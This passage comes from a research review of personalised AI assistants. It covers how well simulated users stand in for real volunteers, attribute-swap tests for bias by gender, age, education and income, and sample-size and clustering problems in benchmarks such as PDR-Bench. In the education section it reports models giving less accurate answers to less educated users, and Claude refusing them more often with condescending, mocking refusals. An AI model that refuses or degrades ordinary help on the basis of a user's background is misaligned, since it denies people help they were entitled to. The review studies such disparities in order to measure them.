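The study covers one system and one profession, and the profiles came from research papers, not from health or financial details. People rated the reports immediately, so their ratings don't show whether a report later saved them time. The judges' test was also deliberately hard because one of the two liked outputs always resembled the disliked one in style. Balepur and colleagues add that a judge trained on more user feedback might succeed.

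They describe PDR-Bench as a similar benchmark built on synthetic data, which is only partly right because its personas came from real volunteers. But those volunteers apparently never rated the reports, so the benchmark could have missed the same kinds of flaw.

### Do simulated users agree with the people they imitate?

The most direct comparison comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each person talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which, then ranked them. *PRISM-X* then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave.

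The simulated users ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the real users. They even reproduced the awkward result that people ranked the assistant lowest when it had their profile in its prompt, largely because its replies were shorter. The two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.98, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only four versions to compare.

The simulation predicted individuals' preferences poorly. It picked the person's favourite version 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 40% when shown the person's real conversations. Perfect accuracy would be unrealistic, because people's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. The simulated users also chose the first version listed 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while real people showed little bias towards position.

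In conversation, simulated users flattered the assistant more than real people did and often repeated phrases from their profiles. They favoured safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Simulated users were also much more alike than the real participants, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. Conversations about wellbeing are among the riskiest for volunteers to share, so good simulations of them would be the most valuable.

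Kirk and colleagues used an older model and a simple method, so newer simulators may do better. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. They had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of real people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake, which made the assistant look more successful than it was. The human customers were also playing assigned roles, so people with a real refund at stake might differ even more from the simulators.

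Special training can help with some tasks. In a test of *HumanLM* (2026), a model trained to imitate users, 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and then read simulated ones. Of those who saw HumanLM's replies, 68.6% found them very similar or nearly identical to their own. But success at imitating Reddit replies evidently doesn't carry over to imitating customers with problems. A version of HumanLM scored only 46.9 in the customer-service study, the lowest of the simulators in that study's main results.

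Judges can also learn from an individual's past behaviour. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gave a judge separate rules for each of five users of a role-playing chatbot. When shown two replies that a user had rated differently, the judge picked the higher-rated one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 61% when the judge could also see how the user had reacted. PersTurnBench, described earlier, found a similarly modest gain from real users' past ratings.

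Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant's success with simulated and real customers on 18 shopping tasks. The simulated success rate differed from the real one by an average of 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who speak standard American English, and by 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among people under 35, the match was also poor for speakers of Indian English. Part of each error is due to chance, because the simulated rates came from only five attempts per task. But the study used the same simulated rates for every group, so chance in those rates can't easily explain the differences between groups.

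### Which tests still need volunteers?

Invented people are enough for tests where researchers can define the right answer in advance. Such tests can check whether an assistant remembers an allergy, notices that a preference has changed or keeps an illness out of an email to an employer. A developer can also use invented people to find obvious faults before asking volunteers to spend time on a system. Simulated ratings may be good enough to reject a clearly worse version, but not to choose between two of similar quality or predict what a particular person will like.

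Volunteers are still needed to find out whether advice is useful to the person who receives it. They are also needed to support any claim that an assistant serves pensioners or low-paid workers well, because an invented pensioner can reveal only the problems that a developer thought of or a model generated.

A team could use both invented people and volunteers. It could publish a benchmark of invented people for anyone to use, and have a smaller group of volunteers try the same systems privately with their own profiles. The volunteers would rate the answers, and the team would publish only the combined ratings. If the two tests ranked the systems differently, the volunteers' ranking would deserve more weight. The team should also compare the results within each group of users, because a simulation that is right on average can still be badly wrong about some groups.

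## Do assistants serve people differently by age, profession or income?

Assistants sometimes give one group worse or more cautious answers than another group with the same need. The best recent evidence concerns gender and race. Experiments have also found differences by education and income, but mostly in models that newer ones have replaced. Results on age are inconsistent, and very few researchers have tested profession. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) mentions only a few studies on age, nationality, disability and similar traits.

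### Wanted and unwanted differences

Someone who asks for plain language wants simpler wording, and someone who states a budget wants a holiday plan that fits it. But nobody wants less accurate facts, advice to ask for a lower salary for the same job, or worse help with a medical problem.

A difference in answers is desirable if it follows from something the user has said, or from a fact that bears on the question, such as how soon they will retire. It is undesirable if it follows from a guess about what people of the user's age, job or income are like, or if it gives someone an answer that anyone would consider worse.

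Some differences are hard to classify as fair or unfair. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommended universities to people of different economic classes. One model, Mistral, suggested universities to "low-class" users that scored 41% lower on reputation than those it suggested to "high-class" users. A poor student may need a cheaper university, but might also qualify for a scholarship at a famous one, and is less likely to apply if the assistant never mentions it.

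An assistant's guess could also be right about a group on average. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) consider this possibility for job negotiations. Women may on average care more than men about flexible hours, so a model that tells women to ask for them may be predicting real preferences. The researchers reply that applying a group average to a woman who has said nothing about her own preferences is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. Their argument is convincing for an assistant, because it could ask her what she wants.

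*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that a demographic profile made five of seven models better on average at matching people's values, but only by making the answers for people in the same group more alike. A 61-year-old with unusual views would tend to get the answer that suits a typical 61-year-old.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The usual way to look for unwanted differences is an attribute-swap test. Researchers hold the question and the user's need fixed, change one fact about the user, and compare the answers. The effect of the change is

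mean Y(q, n, a) − mean Y(q, n, b)

where q is the question, n is the need, a and b are two versions of the attribute, and Y is whatever the researchers measure, such as a recommended salary or the share of correct answers.

Suppose the vet from Leeds asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. A tester could replace "vet" with "office cleaner" and expect the same answer. Age is harder to swap, because it can change what the user needs. If the vet asks how to invest £20,000, changing the age from 61 to 31 usually means a longer wait until retirement. To keep the need the same, both versions would have to state that the user needs the money in three years. Salary tests have to hold even more details constant: *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) specifies the field and level of each job, and sets every job in Denver in 2024.

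The formula uses averages because a model can answer the same question differently each time. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) sent each request to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times. The proportion of savings it recommended putting into shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. In another part of the study, labelling a request as a woman's instead of a man's lowered the recommendation by 0.54 points. One answer to a man and one to a woman are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot treats them differently. A tester would need about 1,200 answers to each version for a gap of 0.54 points to be twice its standard error.

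Whether an assistant appears fair also depends on which behaviour is measured. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that two models answered people of different identities equally often, but that tone and the amount of hedging varied with the person's identity. Both models would have passed a fairness test that counted only refusals.

### Tests by gender

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, made the method well known. The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, generated answers under different stored first names, and had a language model compare the results. They defined first-person fairness as fairness to the person using a chatbot, whereas earlier research had mostly looked at people evaluated by software, such as job applicants.

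A study found no significant difference in quality between answers to users with male-sounding names and answers to users with female-sounding names. Fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers showed a harmful gender stereotype, although the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The study covered gender and race, and the models it tested are now outdated.

Born and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower task. They sent 80,000 queries about job offers to four models, giving candidates the same qualifications and signalling gender through names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The models also prioritised remote work and parental leave more for women, and company shares and relocation help more for men,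 although none of the queries mentioned children or preferences.

These two results are compatible because most everyday requests give a model little opportunity to stereotype anyone. An average across all requests can look excellent even when one important kind of advice is unequal. A woman who asked for a salary target would have no way of knowing that a man with her qualifications got a higher one.

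Born and colleagues also varied age and occupation in their experiment, but treated both mainly as controls. In a preliminary study of 6,000 queries, men got higher targets at both ages tested, 35 and 45, and in all three occupations. They don't report whether the models advised 45-year-olds differently from 35-year-olds.

### Age

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on age. The researchers took about 8,000 real conversations from PRISM, the study of people's preferences about AI that PersonaLens drew on, and placed each one before a fixed question. The same question about a symptom might follow a chat with a 25-year-old or a 70-year-old. A doctor had checked that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking.

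Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, changed their answers with the user's age. They were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries to them for the same job and qualifications.

The salary differences were small. The largest average gap by gender and ethnicity was just over $400. The medical result is more worrying, because an older person who stays at home with a serious symptom could die. But the researchers chose the medical questions on which each model was least certain, which made any influence of the earlier conversation easier to detect. That conversation would probably matter less in clear-cut cases.

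Other studies don't show a consistent disadvantage for older people. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a stored user profile and then a standard test of emotional understanding, which asks what someone in a short story most likely feels. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher when the profile described an older user, but Qwen3 4B scored lower with elderly users than with middle-aged ones.

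In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a language model decided what companies should offer people who had complained. It was slightly more generous when complaints were written in the style of older people. The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand, which makes the result more trustworthy, but it may not apply to assistants because the model was awarding compensation, not helping a user. Developers can't yet assume that a model favours or disfavours older users, so they have to test each model on each kind of advice.

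### Profession and education

There is very little evidence on profession. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found that it associated people in lower-prestige occupations with lower competence. This is reason to suspect that a cleaner might get worse help than a lawyer, but it doesn't show that this happens.

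Profession is also awkward to test because it is often useful information about the user. A vet who asks about painkillers for a dog can make use of technical terms and exact doses, while a cleaner who asks the same question may prefer an explanation. A fair test needs questions to which the user's job is irrelevant, such as the one about the landlord's deposit.

There is more evidence on education, but the clearest is old. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education. On science exam questions, Claude's accuracy clearly fell, while GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant.

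Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers of English almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers counted about 44% of its refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude had answered the same questions correctly for other people.

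Personalisation cannot justify this difference, since a less educated person doesn't want a wrong answer to a science question. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All three models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study on 2026 models.

### Income and class

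In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain maths and science problems to invented students in India and the United States. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all now at least a year old. The 100 student profiles for each country varied in income, gender, disability, type of school and other characteristics.

Family income affected the difficulty of the explanations in every model and in both countries. The effect size (the gap between groups divided by the spread within them) ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, or from small to large by the usual convention. Disadvantages also accumulated, and the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 school grades.

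Gupta and colleagues treat a simpler explanation as a worse one, which is debatable. They calculated grade levels with readability formulas, which mostly count long words and long sentences, and a good teacher avoids both. Because the students were invented, the study couldn't measure whether anyone learned less.

The results for students at the same college are more persuasive. At India's elite engineering institutes, students from poor families or oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those for privileged classmates. Admission to such a college is much better evidence of ability than family income is, and students who wanted simpler wording could have asked for it.

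Fang and colleagues looked at class more broadly. They wrote two versions of 30 user profiles, one with money, good connections and a supportive background, and one without. They then gave 15 models the test of emotional understanding, after removing nine of its 42 questions whose right answer might reasonably depend on who was asking. In one remaining question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he feels joy, regardless of the user's wealth.

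Seven models scored significantly differently with the two versions (percentage correct):

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
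| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the seven models scored higher for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points. The exception, Qwen2.5 7B, had the largest gap, scoring nearly 7 points higher for disadvantaged users. For several models, adding any profile lowered the score more than switching from an advantaged profile to a disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost almost 11 points with an advantaged profile and less than 3 more with a disadvantaged one.

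The two versions differed in family and connections as well as money, so income alone may not explain the gaps. These models are also old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

Training can reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding correct answers and penalising the influence of irrelevant profiles. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged ones, though the model became slightly worse at following instructions. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) instead had the assistant work out which stored preferences were relevant to a request. This fixed 80% of the bad cases they had found in a large commercial assistant, though it may not help every group equally.

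A model may also guess a user's finances when the profile leaves them out. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o to advise invented people in India and estimate their wealth. In one set of profiles, the model's estimates averaged about 204,000 rupees for people with a college education and 52,000 for the "uneducated". Such guesses may be reasonable as averages, but a thrifty labourer could get advice meant for someone with no savings. The paper's percentages for the gender gap need more caution. It reports that stating the person's district shrinks the gap in total resources after advice to 7.9%, but its own averages imply about 47%.

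### Stated facts and writing style

Leaving income out of a profile doesn't hide it completely, because people of different classes write differently. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder and supplied 6,482 of their real prompts. Prompts averaged 27 words among people on the lowest three steps and 18 among those on the highest three. People lower on the ladder also used more concrete words and were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you".

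These are weak clues. A simple program that guessed class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. The study didn't examine the answers people got, so it shows how an assistant could pick up on class but not that any assistant does.

Choukhmane and colleagues found a way to separate the effect of a stated fact from the effect of writing. They had 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice in their own words. They kept the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some requests by women therefore carried a man's label, and the other way round. They then estimated

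Y = β_D × (a woman wrote it) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + controls

where Y is the recommended change in the proportion of savings held in diversified share funds. The result was −0.96 percentage points for β_D and −0.54 for β_S. About two-thirds of the gap came from what women and men wrote, and one-third from the label. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

The way people wrote their requests also affected results for those who knew less about finance. The researchers simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice throughout their working lives. Requests from people who got at least one of five financial questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, a difference of $46,000, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares.

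It is hard to say whether this difference is unwanted. Someone who asks about savings accounts and is told about them has no obvious complaint, and more shares would be wrong for the vet because he needs his money soon. But people who know little about investing often don't know what to ask, so a good adviser would mention the alternatives.

A developer could try to remove the influence of style by rewriting every request in the same neutral language. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested this on complaints and found that it reduced some gaps between groups but reversed others. Rewording the same complaint also often changed the amount of money awarded, and little of this variation was related to the kind of person whose style was used. Two people from the same group can therefore be treated unequally just because they phrase things differently, and comparing group averages would not reveal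 this.

### Are attribute-swap tests too artificial?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their set-up is unusual. Few people begin a question with a short biography, or write "I am a woman" before asking about pensions. A model may treat such a statement as a hint that it should affect the answer. The objection is weaker for personalised assistants, because their software often adds stored facts about the user alongside the question.

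More seriously, the result can depend on how the test reveals the attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender through first names, earlier conversations and stated labels. They also signalled race through dialect. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models.

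The choice of signal affected a model's answers more than the race it was meant to convey. The shifts in answers for Black and white users with the same kind of signal had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with only about 0.66 for the same group with different signals. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, two signals gave significant gaps in opposite directions. A test with only one signal would have disagreed with the majority about who was worse off 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

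Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women, while Born and colleagues found that a later Llama model recommended lower ones. The results may differ partly because the earlier study used real conversations and the later one used names and pronouns.

Kearney and colleagues partly answered the objection by studying real conversations, where they added no labels and still found differences. But real conversations also differ in length, topic and vocabulary, and some users may have stated their age or gender. Tonneau and colleagues found that the reading difficulty of a prompt affected the answers in all nine combinations. When they asked the models to guess the user's race from earlier conversations, the models identified Black users less than 2% of the time. So if medical advice changes after a chat with an older person, the model might be reacting to the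 subject of the chat and not to the person's age. This would still be unfair if it happened mostly to older people, but removing their age from the profile wouldn't fix it.

Swapping a user's attributes can show that a model reacts to a fact it should ignore, but it poorly measures how much a typical user loses. Choukhmane and colleagues came closest to measuring both by randomly assigning gender and race labels to requests that people wrote themselves. The same design would work for age, profession and income, as long as each request stated the need clearly enough that the label shouldn't change the advice.

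## Are the volunteers varied enough to show unfairness?

PDR-Bench's 25 volunteers may well be varied, but they are too few to show whether an assistant serves people of different ages, professions and incomes equally well. Liang and colleagues say they made the tasks and profiles diverse "across age, profession, income, and life stage" to ensure fairness and reduce bias. However, the paper gives scores for each system without breaking them down by the volunteers' age or income.

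A test population is varied if every group of interest appears in it. It is representative if each group's share matches its share of a larger population, such as everyone who uses the assistant. It has enough statistical power if a real difference between groups would probably show up in the results. These aims can conflict. By an estimate explained below, about a tenth of American ChatGPT users are 65 or older, so a representative group of 25 volunteers would include only two or three of them.

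### Sixty combinations and 25 people

Sorting volunteers into four age bands, five occupational groups and three income bands gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. These categories are an assumption, since Liang and colleagues don't publish their own. Each volunteer fits only one combination, so 25 volunteers leave at least 35 empty. Adding two genders makes 120 combinations, with at least 95 empty.

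Some combinations of traits hardly exist, such as being retired and under 30, so a benchmark doesn't need volunteers who have them. Others matter a lot, because an assistant might serve most older people and most people on low incomes well but fail older people on low incomes. A benchmark can't reveal that failure if none of its volunteers are both older and on a low income.

The groups are easier to cover one at a time. Twenty-five people could include five from each occupational group or eight from each income band, so PDR-Bench probably passes the basic test of variety. But its design makes the groups hard to compare. Each task has five volunteers, and the main experiments kept only three "representative" ones. Volunteers also chose their own tasks. If older volunteers mostly chose health care, and assistants write poor reports on health care, older people would seem badly served even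 if younger people would have got equally poor reports.

Scores are also hard to compare between groups, because the judge model writes separate criteria for each volunteer. A 5 for a student and a 5 for a retired teacher are based on different criteria. If one group scores lower, its reports could be worse or its criteria could be harder to meet.

### Who takes part in these studies?

Few researchers have tried as hard to recruit a broad group as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes their study of people's preferences about AI, which had 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. For Britain and the United States, they recruited samples of 300 matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many willing participants wouldn't crowd out the others.

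PRISM's volunteers still lean towards white, Western and educated people, and all of them speak English. Even the British and American samples differed somewhat from recent census figures. PRISM also recorded employment status but not income or occupation. So although it is 60 times the size of PDR-Bench, it can't show whether an assistant serves cleaners as well as it serves lawyers.

The table compares PRISM with its follow-up, PRISM-X, and with the ChatGPT users whose stored memories Dash and colleagues examined. The last column describes the European job seekers in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed them about sharing sensitive information.

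| | ChatGPT donors | PRISM | PRISM-X | Job seekers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80 | 1,500 | 530 | 795 |
| Men | 72.5% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 53.5% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 66.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| Aged 65 or older | 2.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| University degree | – | 58.5% | 59.8% | 74.2% |

All four groups came from Prolific, a website for paid research. Its members are comfortable with computers and used to answering strangers' questions, and quotas for age or gender don't change that.

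Kirk and colleagues report that the people who returned for PRISM-X had a similar demographic profile to the original group. That is true of the large categories but not of the least educated. PRISM had 43 participants who hadn't completed secondary school, and PRISM-X had five. Their return rate was about 12%, compared with 35% overall, although a few may have finished school in between. Because they were only 3% of PRISM, their loss barely changes the other percentages.

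### Who refuses?

People who agree to share their data often don't go through with it. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people said they were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. People who trusted researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish. The paper adds that the resulting bias may differ between online services, so a correction that works for one may not work for another.

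Most of the selection may happen at the first request for data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, and obtained Prolific histories from 425 of them. The 425 had used ChatGPT about as often as the other 342, and the two groups had no large demographic differences. This is reassuring about second requests, but it can't show how the 767 differed from people who had never donated anything.

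Some people are missing because they don't use assistants. *AI is from the devil*, a survey of 422 people by Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, found that users of online assistants generally had fewer privacy concerns than non-users. Most non-users said they had no need or opportunity to use one, so privacy isn't the main reason they don't. Still, a test with current users will probably include too few of the people who would mind most about an assistant storing their medical history.

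### Who uses assistants now?

The donors in the study by Dash and colleagues don't closely resemble ChatGPT's users. Men made up 72.5% of the donors, but Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in February, found that equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, which could have raised the share of men, because men use chatbots more often, as Park (2026) also notes in *The Gender Gap in AI*. But even among daily users, men are only about 57%, since 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily, assuming the population has equal numbers of each.

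Older people are also scarce among the donors. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of all adults and 19% of those aged 65 or older said they use ChatGPT. If people aged 65 or older make up 23% of American adults, an assumption based on population figures, they make up about 10% of ChatGPT users (0.23 × 19 / 44). They made up 2.5% of the donors. The comparison is rough because only a third of the donors were American.

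Chatbot use also rises with income. Pew Research Center found that 41% of people with lower incomes use chatbots, as do 49% of those with middle incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that, in June 2025, 40.2% of households earning less than $25,000 had recently used AI, compared with 76.7% of those earning $150,000 or more.

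A team therefore has to decide whom its sample should represent. A sample that matches current users makes sense for estimating how satisfied they are, but it would leave out anyone who has stopped using an assistant because it gave them poor advice. To learn whether assistants could serve poorer or older people equally well, a team should recruit from the whole population, including people who rarely use assistants.

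The population of AI users also changes over time, so a sample that matched users when a team recruited it may no longer match them when the paper comes out. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Among the people who took part in both PRISM and PRISM-X, daily use rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025.

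Liang and colleagues don't claim that PDR-Bench is representative or name a population that the volunteers should match. Its average scores therefore describe 25 Chinese-speaking people and can't be generalised to all assistant users.

### How large a gap could 25 people reveal?

Suppose the 25 volunteers split evenly by income, with about eight in each band, and a team compares the average personalisation scores of two bands. Some difference will appear by chance even if the assistant serves both equally well. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. The smallest gap that meets both conditions is approximately

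gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and SD is the standard deviation of their average scores, which measures how much individuals differ. Liang and colleagues don't publish this spread, so the table assumes that it is 1 point on their 10-point scale.

| People in each income band | People in all three bands | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
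| 8 | 24 | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 48 | 1.0 points |
| 32 | 96 | 0.7 points |
| 63 | 189 | 0.5 points |
| 175 | 525 | 0.3 points |

With eight people in each income band, a gap between bands would have to be about 1.4 points to be reliably visible, or about 1.5 by a more exact method for small groups. Having a volunteer's stated persona added less than that for all ten systems, between 0.27 and 1.00 points. An assistant could therefore give one income band the full benefit of personalisation and another none, and PDR-Bench would probably not detect it.

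If the true gap were half a point, a test with eight people in each band would detect it only about one time in six. Finding no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that there is no gap. Even if the two averages were equal, the real gap could plausibly be as large as a point in either direction.

The smallest detectable gap depends on the assumed spread in volunteers' scores. It would fall to 0.7 if scores typically differed by only half a point, and rise to 2.8 if they differed by 2 points. Even 0.7 is slightly more than the average gain of 0.62 from a persona.

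Small groups also produce false alarms when a team makes many comparisons. Four age bands, five occupational groups and three income bands allow 6 + 10 + 3 = 19 comparisons between pairs of groups. With ten systems, there are 190 comparisons. At the 5% level, nine or ten of these would appear significant even if every system treated everyone equally. The team should choose a few comparisons in advance, or require stronger evidence for each.

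A team can calculate how many participants it needs before it recruits anyone. He et al. did this for their survey and concluded that they needed at least 626.

Comparing systems takes fewer people than comparing groups, because each person can try every system. Someone who always gives low marks will give them to all the systems, so this habit cancels out. In PRISM-X, 530 people each rated four versions of an assistant, which was enough to detect a difference of 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. When a team compares age groups, each person belongs to only one group, so differences between individuals don't cancel out in the same way. The attribute-swap tests described in the previous section avoid this problem by changing the stated age in the same request, but they can't show whether real 70-year-olds find the advice useful.

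### Why 250 questions aren't 250 people

PDR-Bench's 250 questions are less useful for comparing groups than their number suggests, because each volunteer accounts for about ten of them and the answers to one person's questions tend to be similar. If an assistant misunderstands the vet from Leeds because he writes tersely, it may misunderstand him ten times. Because all ten errors would come from one person, they wouldn't show that the assistant misunderstands vets in general.

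Statisticians call this clustering. Its effect depends on ρ (rho), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If N is the total number of answers and m is the number per person, the answers contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the quality of one answer about the vet doesn't predict the quality of the next, and all 250 count. If ρ is 1, an assistant does equally well on all of a person's questions, and only 25 count. The true value of ρ for PDR-Bench is unknown, so the table shows several possible values. In the main experiments, m was about six.

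| Assumed ρ | All 250 questions | The 150 questions in the main experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 132 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 43 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and individual answers, rather than people's averages, have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is a more favourable assumption than the one in the earlier table. Eight people with six answers each then provide as much information as about 19 independent answers, and the smallest detectable gap between two income bands is about 0.9 points. Running all 250 questions would reduce that gap only to 0.85 points, while doubling the number of volunteers, with six questions each, would reduce it to 0.64.

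Asking each person more questions can't make up for having too few people, because the effective number never exceeds the number of people divided by ρ. For 25 people and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 83. The same limit applies to much larger datasets. The one from which Dash and colleagues drew their 80 donors, described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), contains 825,000 exchanges from 300 people. With the same ρ, and if everyone had contributed equally, these would count as only about 1,000 independent exchanges for estimating an average across users.

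Researchers can allow for clustering when they analyse their data. Kirk and colleagues treated each participant's conversations as a cluster when they calculated the uncertainty in PRISM's results, and PRISM-X used a statistical model that gives every participant a personal baseline. These methods prevent researchers from being overconfident in their results, but they don't increase the number of participants. PDR-Bench's data are also clustered by task, because several volunteers share each task, so a full analysis would allow for clustering by both participant and task.

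### Quotas, oversampling and weighting

A quota fixes in advance how many people the team will accept from each group. It prevents the easiest people to recruit from filling every place. But a team that sets separate quotas for age and income can meet both and still recruit no older people on low incomes. To avoid this, it has to set quotas for the combinations it cares about.

Oversampling means recruiting a small group in a higher proportion than its share of the population. Suppose a team wants to detect a half-point gap between ChatGPT users aged 65 or older and everyone else, again with a standard deviation of 1 point. A representative sample, with 10% in the older group, would need about 350 people, but 126 would be enough if the team recruited 63 from each group. In one study, He and colleagues used oversampling after their first participants were mostly white. They recruited another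 300 people who weren't white, which lowered the white share of the final sample to 60.4%.

An oversampled group distorts the overall average, but weighting can correct this. Each person's answers count in proportion to

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

If the true share of older people is 10%, the two ChatGPT donors aged 65 or older each get a weight of 4, and everyone else gets a weight of about 0.92. The weighted sample then has the right proportion of older people, but only two individuals represent them all. If one is a retired programmer, that person provides half of the evidence about older users.

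Weighting also makes an average less precise, because the average then depends more on a few people. In this example, the 80 donors give about as much precision as 65 people with equal weights. Pew Research Center allows for this in its survey by treating the 127 respondents who had heard nothing about AI as an effective sample of 97, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

Weighting can't make up for a group with no volunteers, or correct for a difference that the team didn't measure. For example, if the older volunteers are unusually confident with technology, giving them more weight makes older people in general look more confident than they are.

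For a benchmark like PDR-Bench, 315 volunteers would allow 63 in each of five occupational groups, and the same people could also fill the age and income bands. At PDR-Bench's average of about $240 per volunteer, the simulated records alone would cost roughly $75,000, which a team could save by using only the stated personas. Even 315 volunteers couldn't separate the effects of age and income if nearly all the young ones were poor students. Putting 63 people into each of the 60 combinations would take 3,780 volunteers, so a realistic team would pick a few combinations it had reason to worry about.

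### Rare people are easy to identify

The people a fairness test most needs are often the easiest to recognise. Suppose the invented city used earlier has 20,000 office workers in their thirties on middle incomes and 50 cleaners over 75. If a profile adds a home town shared by 1 resident in 300, about 67 office workers still fit, but the expected number of cleaners is only 0.17. Giving the home town is therefore fairly harmless for an office worker but exposes a cleaner. As a result, oversampling places more of the privacy risk on small groups.

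Researchers have resolved this conflict in different ways. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students and collected no demographic details. This protected the students, but nobody can check whether the findings hold equally for men and women, or even say which subjects the students were taking.

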